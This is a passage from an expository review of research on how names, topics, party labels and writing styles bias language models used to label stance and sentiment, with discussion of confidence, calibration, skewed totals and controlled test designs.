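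Some names had a large effect. On a scale from −1 to +1, Adolf Hitler averaged −0.81, Joseph Stalin −0.34, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. The positive effects were smaller. The Italian anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone averaged +0.14 and John F. Kennedy +0.13. If Hitler's score is a plain average, the models labelled at least 81% of the sentences naming him negative, although only a third of the original sentences were negative.

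Le Pen's score has another possible cause. One of the nine solved examples in the prompt was about her. It reports that two candidates will try to win over voters who backed her ideas, and its label is "negative". A model could learn from it that a fairly neutral sentence about a far-right politician should get a negative label. The example can't explain the scores of Hitler or Stalin, but it makes the result for the far right harder to interpret.

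Elbouanani and colleagues also found that larger models had stronger biases. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was more negative about far-right politicians and more positive about left-wing ones than the 8-billion version, and the two sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model family, differed in the same way. This seems to contradict the idea that small models rely more on association because they learn less about unusual wording. But a larger model probably also recognises more of the 1,319 politicians and has more information about them. In the formula for w, this would make the model's expectation stronger even if the sentence received its full weight. The larger models were also more accurate overall, which would be surprising if they were making too little use of the sentences.

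Aya Expanse, a model that the Canadian company Cohere trained for many languages, showed stronger biases in Arabic, Russian and Chinese than the other models did. Its training relied heavily on text translated from languages such as English, and Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the associations came with the translations. That is plausible, but results from one model aren't enough to establish it.

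The experiment shows that names change labels, but it provides much weaker evidence that models underweight explicit wording. Many of the news sentences express sentiment indirectly, and no model's F1 score exceeded 0.74 on English prompts with the original names. When a sentence is unclear, even a reader with w = 1 will rely on knowledge of the person. Detecting the shortcut would require separate results for the clearest sentences, to check whether a disliked name can make a model label plain praise as criticism.

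### Invented names as a partial fix

If real names cause the variation, replacing them should reduce it. Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician that matched the person's gender, birth year and country, then reran the experiment. The inconsistency scores fell, most of the political differences disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases.

Some bias remained. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. Among the invented names, Talita Ribeiro scored highest at +0.036, and Vladimir Antonov and János Sárközi tied for lowest at −0.057. These effects are tiny compared with those of the real names. The lowest two may have scored low because they recall Vladimir Putin and Nicolas Sarkozy.

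The researchers conclude that political associations are the main source of the bias. The swap rules out gender, age and nationality as the main cause, but a real name also carries a personal reputation. For example, people can expect a sentence about Hitler to be negative without knowing his place on the political spectrum.

Replacing real names with invented ones is an easy precaution when labelling text in bulk, but it also removes information. Under the SemEval-2016 instructions, a tweet that praises Trump counts as opposition to Clinton, and a model can infer this only if it recognises both names. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a topic such as the death penalty, because an invented punishment would change what the sentence is about.

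### When the party is the speaker

A party's name can also tell the reader who wrote a sentence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested how this affects models by repeating an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on people in 2018. The experiment used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." In four of the five conditions, a party name followed "We", as in "We Greens stand for", and the fifth had no party name.

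In the original experiment, ten people each labeled all 200 statements as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration, with the party assigned at random. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave two GPT models and two Llama models every statement in all five conditions, repeated each run ten times and kept the majority label. The table shows how far each party name moved the log-odds of a more positive label, compared with no party.

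| Party named | Position | Effect on people | Effect on models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greens | far left | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats | centre left | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party | centre right | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party | far right | −0.80 | −2.77 |

Naming the Greens multiplied the odds of a more positive label by about three for people and nine for models. People ignored the two centrist parties, while the models reacted to the Social Democrats too. The effect of the People's Party is less certain, because it disappears when the analysis doesn't adjust for differences between statements.

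The size of the main result also depends on the choice of analysis. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report that the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" answer by 22 percentage points for people and 45.6 points for models, but elsewhere they put the effect on models at 13.9 points. Under the published coefficients, the two model figures can both be right. The 45.6-point effect applies to a middling statement, which the models would otherwise call neutral about 77% of the time. The 13.9-point effect is close to an average over all 200 statements, where the share labelled positive rises from about 42% to 56%.

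Coefficients in this kind of regression also get larger when answers are less noisy. The models were set to give their most probable answer, and a majority vote then removed more of the randomness. Steadier answers could therefore explain part of the gap between models and people.

Taking the party into account may be reasonable. "A modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and it probably means something more welcoming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that such cues can improve labels if the model's associations are correct. Their results combine vague statements with explicit ones, so they don't show whether naming the Freedom Party can make a model mislabel a statement that plainly welcomes immigrants.

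This experiment also changed the speaker and kept the target, immigration, the same. It is therefore evidence for reliance on who is speaking, a rival cause of wrong labels, and only indirectly for topical association. Both causes create a similar practical problem. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's. A researcher who checked the model only on the first group would overestimate how well it labels the second.

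### Hiding or replacing a political target

An experimenter can hide a name instead of replacing it with another. Maab, Hassan and Haider (2026), in *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?*, took about 3,700 sentences from American news media and had GPT-4o rewrite them in three ways, replacing a political target with a pronoun ("they"), a vague description ("the movement") or an opposing entity. Four small open models then judged whether each sentence was biased and whether it leaned left, centre or right.

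Referring to the target by a pronoun or a vague description changed Qwen-14B's left, centre or right label in 24.7% of the sentences, but its bias label in only 4.4%. Maab and colleagues infer that models judge bias from explicit wording but political leaning partly from the target.

The low figure has a simpler explanation. Qwen-14B's precision and recall imply that it called about 92% of the original sentences biased, and a model that gives nearly the same answer every time is unlikely to change it. The high figure is also hard to interpret, because the model's labels for political leaning were right only 48% of the time on the original sentences. Many of those labels may have been near-guesses that any rewording could change.

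Political leaning also depends on the target in a way that stance does not. One of the sentences calls Black Lives Matter a religious cult that is hostile to Christianity. If "the movement" replaces the name, the sentence is just as hostile to its target, but the reader loses the main clue that the writer is on the right. A model should then be less certain about the leaning, so a changed leaning label could mean that the model read the sentence correctly.

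This problem is worse when the swap uses opposing entities. In the same example, the rewrite exchanges the two names, so that Christianity becomes the cult. The sentence now leans left, if it has a leaning at all. Llama-8B's accuracy on political leaning fell from 54.0% to 46.2% when opposing entities replaced the first target, but some of that drop may come from correct answers that no longer match the original label. Maab and colleagues acknowledge that these rewrites can change the leaning. A swap is valid only if the correct answer is still known afterwards, which is hard to arrange.

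In an earlier study, *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2024), changing only the wording of the target in the question had much less effect. The study asked eight older models about texts on American politicians. The average F1 was 0.39 with the full name, 0.38 with a description such as "Republican Candidate" and 0.37 with only the surname. Average scores can hide changes, since a label that becomes wrong can offset one that becomes right. Still, these scores show no sign that naming the party instead of the person caused widespread misreading.

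### Single words and styles of writing

Associations can also come from ordinary words. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *polarity association bias* for a stereotypical link between a word or situation and an emotion. For instance, a model that associates long hours with misery might label the invented sentence "My sister worked a double shift on Sunday" negative, even though it only reports a fact.

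Chen and colleagues examined five widely used models and found a moderate to strong degree of this bias. The words associated with it came from many linguistic and psychological categories. The errors were misread neutral statements, which are also the most common type of error in argument classification. Some apparent topic effects may therefore be word effects, since a web page about the death penalty contains many words like "murder" and "victim". However, Chen and colleagues report only correlations between words and errors. To show that a word caused an error, one would have to replace it with a neutral synonym and see whether the label changed.

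A model may also associate a way of writing with one side of a debate. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested this with five older models, including GPT-3.5. They sorted real posts by dialect (African American English or Standard American English) and by readability, using a score that falls as sentences and words get longer.

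Their main measure is a difference in recall:

P(model answers "for" | post is "for", group A) − P(model answers "for" | post is "for", other groups)

A value of zero means the model recognises support equally well in both groups. The researchers calculated the same difference for "against".

The clearest result was for marijuana. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition in simply written posts than in complex ones, and the difference reached 0.4 for Mistral. The models apparently associated simple writing with support for marijuana and complex writing with opposition. A general association between marijuana and support can't explain this, because the topic was the same in both groups. On abortion, complexity made almost no difference.

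These comparisons are between different posts, and nobody rewrote a post to make it simpler. Opponents who write long sentences may also state their position more clearly. There are also few posts to compare. The dataset has 626 about marijuana, about 180 of them opposed, and the study divides them into four levels of complexity. Dubreuil and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random samples, but resampling the same posts doesn't add new ones.

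The evidence on dialect is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that models associate African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, but the detailed results report this for only one model, Flan-T5, and describe the effect as small. Across the five models, the average size of the dialect differences was between 0.04 and 0.09. The data include only 339 tweets in African American English, divided among three politicians and two stances, so chance alone could produce differences of about 0.05.

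### What uneven recall can and can't show

Recall is also the basis of the target-preference measure of Li and colleagues, the standard deviation of a model's recalls for the different stances toward a target, averaged over targets. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the texts against a target, 60% of those in favour and 30% of those that are neither. The average recall is 60%, so the standard deviation, or spread, is

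√((30² + 0² + 30²) / 3) = √600 ≈ 24.5 points

Here are the values for each target in SemEval-2016, with macro-F1 for comparison. They are mainly of historical interest, since both models are very old.

| Target | LLaMA-2 spread | LLaMA-2 F1 | GPT-3.5 spread | GPT-3.5 F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atheism | 15.1 | 48.9 | 5.8 | 27.5 |
| Climate change | 30.0 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 60.4 |
| Feminist movement | 24.4 | 58.3 | 24.2 | 57.5 |
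| Hillary Clinton | 11.6 | 73.6 | 28.7 | 62.0 |
| Legalization of abortion | 6.8 | 59.4 | 27.0 | 56.8 |

GPT-3.5 was about equally bad at recognising all three labels on atheism, which is the only reason it appears almost unbiased there. The measure also doesn't show which label the model favoured. A model that hardly ever answers "neither" can have a large spread without preferring either side.

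That may explain GPT-3.5's score of 28.4 on VAST, its highest on any dataset. Li and colleagues calculated one spread for all the VAST topics together, so this figure can't reflect a preference about any particular target. On P-Stance, a collection of tweets that are each for or against one of three American politicians, GPT-3.5 averaged only 5.4 and LLaMA-2 9.1. With two labels, the spread is half the difference between the recalls. LLaMA-2's value of 15.8 for Donald Trump therefore means it recognised one side's tweets about 32 percentage points more often than the other's.

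Even such a large difference doesn't show that the model associated Trump with one stance, because one side's tweets may have been harder to read, as arguments for unpopular positions may be. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.53 between spread and F1 and interpret it as a sign that bias harms performance. Uneven difficulty could also explain this correlation, because hard texts on one side would both increase the spread and lower F1.

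Ng and colleagues' results also suggest that the texts matter. The gap in accuracy between left-leaning and right-leaning stances depended mostly on the dataset, and the models didn't differ significantly from one another.

One of the errors that Li and colleagues attribute to preference looks more like a misreading. In a tweet about abortion, the writer attacks "prochoice" people who circumcise their babies as hypocrites. The model answered "favour" and explained that the author is pro-choice. It had apparently applied the label to the writer instead of the people under attack. A preference for legal abortion could have made that mistake more likely, but a model without one could make it too.

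Name swaps avoid the problem of uneven difficulty because every name appears in the same sentences. If LLaMA-2 had labelled the Trump tweets again with another politician's name in them, and the gap had disappeared, that would suggest the gap came from Trump's name rather than the wording.

### Source labels and human readers

People react to labels as well, sometimes more than models do. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 Americans read news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy such as a slippery slope. The comments were labeled as the work of a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, or left unlabeled. Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same task with the same labels.

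| Description of the author | Average human rating of fallacious comments |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |

Labeling a bad argument as human-written raised people's ratings of it by almost a whole point. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and got similar ratings under every label, so people who believed a human had written the comments were much worse at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label, and no two labels differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

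This is the reverse of the Austrian result, where party names affected models more than people. The newer study used more recent models, which may partly explain the difference, but the cues are also very different. A party's name is evidence of its position on immigration, while the label "Written by a human" is almost no evidence of whether an argument is valid, so the models were right to ignore that label. Nahar and colleagues also chose comments on politically neutral subjects, which gave the models few strong associations to draw on.

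## Why the errors can be confident and do not cancel out

Topical association pulls all the sentences on a topic toward the same label and raises the model's confidence in that label. This makes even a moderate error rate harder to tolerate. A researcher with a hundred thousand labelled posts can't reread them all, and checking only the low-confidence labels will catch fewer of these errors. The errors are also less likely to fall evenly on both sides and cancel in the totals.

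### Confidence and calibration

*Confidence* is a number meant to show how likely an answer is to be right, and researchers commonly measure it in three ways. They can read the *token probability*, which is the probability the model gave to the word "against" before printing it. They can ask the model for a percentage, as Pietroń and colleagues did. Or they can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the answer recurs.

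*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be reliable when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa. Token probabilities can also vary with the set-up. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. In 8 of 20 settings, this reversed which of the two measures looked better.

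A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total number of answers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) uses ten bins to study zero-shot detection of fake news. It also randomises whether the letter A stands for "real" or "fake", because models tend to favour A whatever the question, which would distort their apparent confidence. Stance prompts that ask for a single letter need the same precaution.

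A model can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring what each text says. Suppose 95 of 100 texts about a policy oppose it, and a model answers "against" with 95% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it misclassifies all five supporting texts. A good calibration score on a mixed collection is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reads incongruent sentences, which may be a small part of the collection.

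### How a topic produces confidence

The weighted log-odds formula shows how confident a misreading can be. The table uses explicit sentences, each worth 50 to 1 on its own, as in the earlier worked example.

| Odds from the topic | Stance of the sentence | Answer with w = 1 | Answer with w = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even | for or against | right, 98% | right, 76% |
| 4 to 1 against | against | right, over 99% | right, 93% |
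| 4 to 1 against | for | right, 93% | wrong, 55% |
| 19 to 1 against | against | right, over 99% | right, 98% |
| 19 to 1 against | for | right, 72% | wrong, 85% |

In the last row, the sentence again counts for only about 3.2 to 1, so the odds are still 5.9 to 1 that the writer is against. The model is more confident in its wrong answer than a sound reader would be in the right one. The sentence would outweigh the topic only if w were above about 0.75.

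A single confidence cut-off would do badly here. Someone who rechecked every label with confidence below 80% would recheck correct answers on the evenly divided topic and accept the error on the most lopsided one. Within each topic, though, the wrong answers have lower confidence than the right ones, so a separate cut-off for each topic might work.

Repeating the question doesn't help much, because every run starts from the same topic expectation. A setting called temperature controls how random the runs are. For a one-word label, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them. Odds of 5.9 to 1 in favor of the wrong label become about 35 to 1, a probability of 97%, and all fifteen of fifteen runs would be wrong about 65% of the time.

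A model generates a stated confidence percentage as text rather than calculating it with a formula, and the number may depend more on how people usually express certainty than on anything in the sentence. If the topic's name strongly favors "against" as the answer, it could also favor a high percentage.

### How well stated confidence tracks errors

Recent tests suggest that stated confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy, though none of them tested stance reading. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen leading models using the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than the benchmark's baseline for calibrated random guessing.

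*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is closer to the problem of association, because it asked six models to infer an author's age from a piece of writing. The correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same confidence every time, averaging 88%, so its confidence was almost useless for judging whether a particular answer was right.

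Instruction tuning and training on human feedback may be part of the reason the errors are confident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both push stated confidence toward high certainty. It also found that models have well-calibrated internal information about their accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the internal signal behind the percentage they state.

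A model's stated confidence in competing answers can add up to more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four answers to a question, only one of which could be right. The ratings always totalled more than 100% on average, and the totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answer being rated was presented as the model's own. So a model that says it is 85% sure of "against" might also say it is 70% sure of "for" if asked. This affects any voting scheme that weights answers by stated confidence.

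Agreement between runs is also an imperfect sign that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model repeats it in all of fifteen additional runs. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, though they made far fewer other errors.

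Methods that look for disagreement between runs did about as well as chance at finding self-consistent errors, almost by definition, since the model repeats these errors across runs. Token probability also did worse on them, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, token probability scored 0.82 at separating right answers from ordinary errors and 0.63 at separating them from self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different models seldom shared the errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Topical errors may overlap more, since models trained on much of the same public writing probably associate topics with similar framings.

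### Errors that better prompts don't fix

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how often models drop a wrong answer when they get a better prompt. Nine models, none newer than early 2025, judged whether online comments were toxic, using 1,000 comments from each of five datasets. The first prompt gave no definition of toxicity. Later prompts added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both. The *rescue rate* is the share of the original errors that a later prompt corrected:

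rescue rate = P(right with the later prompt | wrong with the first)

The overall rate was 34.8%, but that apparently includes prompts with definitions from the wrong dataset, so it doesn't measure only the effect of better prompts. The correct definition alone did no better. It raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0% and changed 11.3% of the answers, which implies that it fixed about 33% of the errors and made about 6% of the right answers wrong.

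Confident errors were the hardest to correct. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and later prompts fixed 51.8% of the errors with ratings between 60 and 70 but only 20.8% of those above 90. Casanova and colleagues also tried a longer exchange with six of the models, adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. This fixed 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the most confident ones.

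Some of these persistent errors may be mistakes in the datasets. If the human label is wrong, a good model should be confident in its answer and no prompt should change it. Casanova and colleagues repeated the test on a dataset designed to reduce one kind of label bias, and every model's rescue rate was still below 50%, so this bias is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't rule out ordinary labelling mistakes.

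The models also received definitions that belonged to other datasets. Narrow definitions, which count only attacks on people's identity, lowered the share of comments labelled toxic by up to 12 percentage points, and broad ones raised it by up to 13. Average confidence was 87.0% with no definition and stayed between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. One wrong definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the right one, but the definition with the lowest accuracy, 76.4%, still came with an average confidence of 88.5%.

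These results all concern definitions of toxicity, so they apply to stance only by analogy. The wrong-definition test is also nearly the reverse of topical association, because the models followed the prompt when they would have done better not to. The test is still relevant to stance because the models' confidence didn't reveal the mismatch.

An appendix does cover stance, using the SemEval-2016 tweets and eight models, but it has no results on confidence or correction. It reports only that models were somewhat more accurate when their own description of the task resembled the official definition. The correlation was 0.295 over 40 model-target pairs, which could be due to chance.

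### A classifier that was 98% sure of its mistakes

Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, collected about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments in Bangla on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. People labelled each comment positive, neutral or negative. The 2,789 wrong predictions analysed had an average confidence of 0.977.

This figure is for BanglaBERT, a relative of BERT trained on the labelled comments, not for a large language model given a zero-shot prompt. BanglaBERT could therefore have learned its associations from the dataset's labels. In a manual check, the prompted models also tended to read neutral comments as negative, but the study gives no confidence figures for them.

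Most of BanglaBERT's errors were on neutral comments. It misclassified 57% of them, labeling 895 negative and 356 positive. Another 531 errors confused positive and negative comments. When the researchers grouped the errors by theme, one group about the protest movement contained 24% of them. In that group, BanglaBERT labeled 81% of the misclassified neutral comments negative. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate political vocabulary with negative sentiment.

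The study didn't test this explanation, and some of its reported figures don't fit it. One political theme makes up over half of the comments, but the study connects only about a third of the errors with it, so comments on that theme were apparently less likely than others to get a wrong label. The 0.977 is also hard to interpret because the study doesn't report BanglaBERT's confidence when it was right. If that was 0.999, a high enough cut-off would still catch many of the errors.

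### The comparison nobody seems to have made

A direct test would compare a model's confidence on congruent and incongruent stance sentences that are equally explicit. No published study appears to have done this. The formula predicts that confidence will be lower on the incongruent sentences but still high enough to look safe on lopsided topics.

The closest result is in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which compared models' answers with no evidence and with conflicting evidence, and measured confidence in three ways. With each measure, conflicting evidence changed accuracy significantly (p = 0.001 to 0.015) but not confidence (p = 0.39 to 0.99). The high p-values don't prove that confidence stayed the same, and the task wasn't stance detection. Still, topical errors would be hard to catch if confidence didn't respond to conflicting evidence.

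### What happens to the totals

Suppose a collection has 500 texts for a policy and 500 against, and a model misreads 22% of the first group and 4% of the second. It labels 110 supporting texts "against" and 20 opposing texts "for", so its total is 590 texts against, or 59%, even though it labels 87% of all the texts correctly.

A larger sample makes the 59% estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 50%. The usual margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 texts and 0.3 points with 100,000.

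In general, if π is the true share against, a the share of "for" texts that the model misreads, and b the share of "against" texts that it misreads, then

reported share against = π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a

The table compares these error rates with a model that misreads 13% of each side.

| True share against | Reported with errors of 22% and 4% | Reported with errors of 13% and 13% |
| --- | --- | --- |
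| 30% | 44% | 35% |
| 50% | 59% | 50% |
| 70% | 74% | 65% |
| 85% | 85% | 76% |

Even-handed errors cancel only when opinion is evenly divided. The lopsided errors cancel when about 85% of the texts are against, so a researcher who checked the model's total on such a collection would miss the errors. The errors also make changes over time look smaller than they are. If opposition fell from 70% to 50%, the first model would report a fall of 15 points instead of 20.

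A total can be wrong even if a reader weighs every sentence correctly. The sound reader in the earlier death penalty example gave doubtful sentences to the majority side, so it would report about 74% against when the truth was 71%. Adding up that reader's probabilities instead of its labels would fix this, because the probabilities are calibrated. The fix doesn't work for a model that ignores the sentences, because the researcher would only be measuring the model's prior about the topic.

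*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports a case of errors that cancel by accident. Zephyr, a small open model, estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, exactly the share in the human labels, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

Kotte also measured totals for stance, and the models undercounted the usual side. In 280 SemEval tweets on legalizing abortion, 67.5% were against. Zephyr classified 27.9% as against, and two other small models classified 43.9% each, because all three labelled many opposing tweets "none". Topical association alone should have raised the share against. Stance totals can therefore be very wrong, but here the models were mostly abstaining, as GPT-4o-mini did on the hardest SemEval tweets.

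### From wrong labels to wrong findings

Social scientists often use labels to estimate an effect, such as whether an event changed opinion. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic errors, such as consistent mistakes on certain topics, which push labels in a predictable direction. It warns that either kind can bias an estimate even when accuracy is high.

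Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to show how much the kind of error matters. They estimated how a drug affected the odds of side effects, using labels that recorded whether each patient had any. The true effect was 1.00 in log-odds.

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mostly in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
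| Misses side effects mostly in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gave the estimate closest to the truth. Topical association could also bias a comparison between two groups of writers if one group took the unpopular side more often, because the model would misread that group's writing more often.

These problems are common in real data. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published research, including stance detection, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best group of models led to a wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real effect. The rate varied from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that their analysis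 accounted for, so careful phrasing alone is unlikely to prevent these errors.

Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, studied a case closer to topical association by testing whether an article's tone toward a topic affects the political leaning a labeller assigns to the article. Chatterjee used 9,830 articles from AllSides, an American site whose experts rate news as left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 scored each article's tone toward its topics. Chatterjee kept these scores fixed and changed only the source of the left-right labels, which was either the experts, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini, or a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on expert labels.

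The analysis used double machine learning, which first predicts both the tone and the label from an article's topics, then looks for a relationship between the parts of each that the predictions leave unexplained. For 1,424 articles about Donald Trump and politics, the table shows how far a change from fairly negative to fairly positive tone toward Trump moved the label to the right. One unit is the distance from left to centre.

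| Source of labels | Macro-F1 against expert labels | Estimated shift to the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | – | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini with further training | 72.5 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.1 | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3 | 54.6 | 0.316 |

The two zero-shot models produced an effect roughly twice as large as the experts' figure, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Chatterjee concludes that accuracy scores don't reveal such distortions. Llama's results support this, since it scored higher than the zero-shot GPT-4o-mini but exaggerated the effect more. However, the most accurate model was also the closest to the experts, and three models are too few to settle the question.

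Chatterjee reached nearly the opposite conclusion about further training in an earlier version of the study, which used only 1,265 articles. There, the further-trained model's labels showed significant effects for three groups of topics and the experts' labels showed none, a difference Chatterjee attributed to shortcut learning. In the larger sample, the experts' labels did show effects, on six topics, so the earlier result was probably due largely to the small sample.

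Neither version altered any articles, so these effects can be called causal only if the list of topics captures every other relevant factor. Llama also scored the tone and supplied one set of labels, so if it misjudged an article's tone, it might misjudge the leaning in the same direction. That could exaggerate the effect measured for Llama, but is less likely to explain the one for GPT-4o-mini. The zero-shot models may have treated tone toward Trump as a sign of the writer's politics more readily than the experts did, which is closer to reading tone as stance than to answering from the topic.

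## Controlled tests that separate reading from association

A test of whether a model answers from topical association has to vary independently the stance the model predicts from the topic alone and the stance the sentence expresses. Counting errors on existing texts varies neither. Swapping politicians' names varies the target, but the sentences remain as explicit or as vague as the original journalists made them. In the full design, an experimenter records the model's prediction for each topic, writes matched sentences for and against every target, has people label them, and only then runs the model on them.

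### Measuring the expectation with the sentence withheld

One way to measure a topic expectation is to run the labelling prompt with "sentence not shown" in place of the sentence and "for" and "against" as the only options. The model then has only the topic to use, so the token probability of "against" measures its expectation. These probabilities can shift with the surrounding text, so averaging over several prompts makes sense. The question has to be about what a writer probably thinks, because the model's own opinion may differ.

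A preference for the word "against" would distort this measurement, but the experimenter can remove it by asking about the opposite target too. Suppose a model gives odds of 6 to 1 (86%) that a writer is against the death penalty, and 3 to 8 (27%) that a writer is against abolishing it. Reversing the target inverts only the topic's odds, so

topic expectation = √(6 ÷ 3/8) = 4, or 4 to 1 against the death penalty

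preference for "against" = √(6 × 3/8) = 1.5, or 1.5 to 1

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, took a similar first step for facts about people. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna the names of 995 public figures, with no other text, and asked for each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. The models recognised 93% to 99% of the figures. Gemini and GPT also marked as recognised 14% to 20% of the control names, which belonged to nobody well known. A stance test needs a similar control, such as an invented law, to show what stance a model gives when there is nothing to know about the topic.

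Expectations can also come from the surrounding conversation. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, took 1,821 Reddit discussions about three families of AI models, removed a user's last message from each, and had a language model predict that user's stance. The predictions matched the labels 77.6% of the time, but the labels came from a language model that was given the whole thread, so the figure measures agreement between models more than accuracy. Still, on a benchmark made from these threads, a model could score about 78% without being given the messages to be classified.

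### Crossing expectation with stated direction

The next step is to put the same wordings into topics that are usually framed differently. The table uses the death penalty, a town library (assuming most writing about town libraries is favorable) and an invented law.

| Target | Expectation | "I support … and would vote to keep it." | "I oppose … and would vote to get rid of it." |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
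| the death penalty | mostly against | incongruent | congruent |
| the town library | mostly for | congruent | incongruent |
| the Tarrow Act | about even | baseline | baseline |

Each wording is congruent for one topic and incongruent for another. If a model misreads "I support" more often than "I oppose" whatever the topic, it will also make the extra errors on the library, where the supportive sentence is congruent. Existing collections don't allow this comparison, because people who defend an unpopular position may write in a more complicated way.

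Each question should also have a reversed version, about abolishing the death penalty or closing the library. An incongruent sentence stays incongruent, but its correct label switches between "for" and "against". A general preference for one label therefore can't create a difference between congruent and incongruent sentences.

Every topic needs neutral sentences too, or the test may find very little topical association in recent models. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 with Jev, a specialised decision model. It reports that the two language models confused "for" and "against" far less often than Jev did, but their rates of error involving "neutral" were much closer to Jev's.

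The neutral sentences should be about the topic, like "There is a vote on the death penalty in November." *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit posts on the Israel–Gaza war, warns that off-topic examples can teach a classifier to use the subject matter as a sign of neutrality. Some neutral sentences could also sound like arguments. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2022), in *Perturbations and Subpopulations for Testing Robustness in Token-Based Argument Unit Recognition*, made such sentences by joining openings like "Pro-abortion politicians think that" to endings that give no reason, then checked them by hand. If a model misreads neutral sentences as "against" on the death penalty and "for" on the library, the topic is the likely cause.

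The number of topics matters more than the number of sentences, since a thousand sentences about the death penalty still test only one expectation. Wang and Song's margins of error reflect this because they resampled whole groups, each made up of a public figure and the matched control names, instead of individual answers. They also explored 300 groups, fixed their predictions, and then tested those predictions on the other 695. A stance test could resample topics and split them in the same way.

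### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

"The death penalty is a just punishment" and "The death penalty is an unjust punishment" form a *minimal pair*. They have the same topic and almost the same words, but opposite labels. A model that answers only from the topic gives both sentences the same label and gets exactly one of them right.

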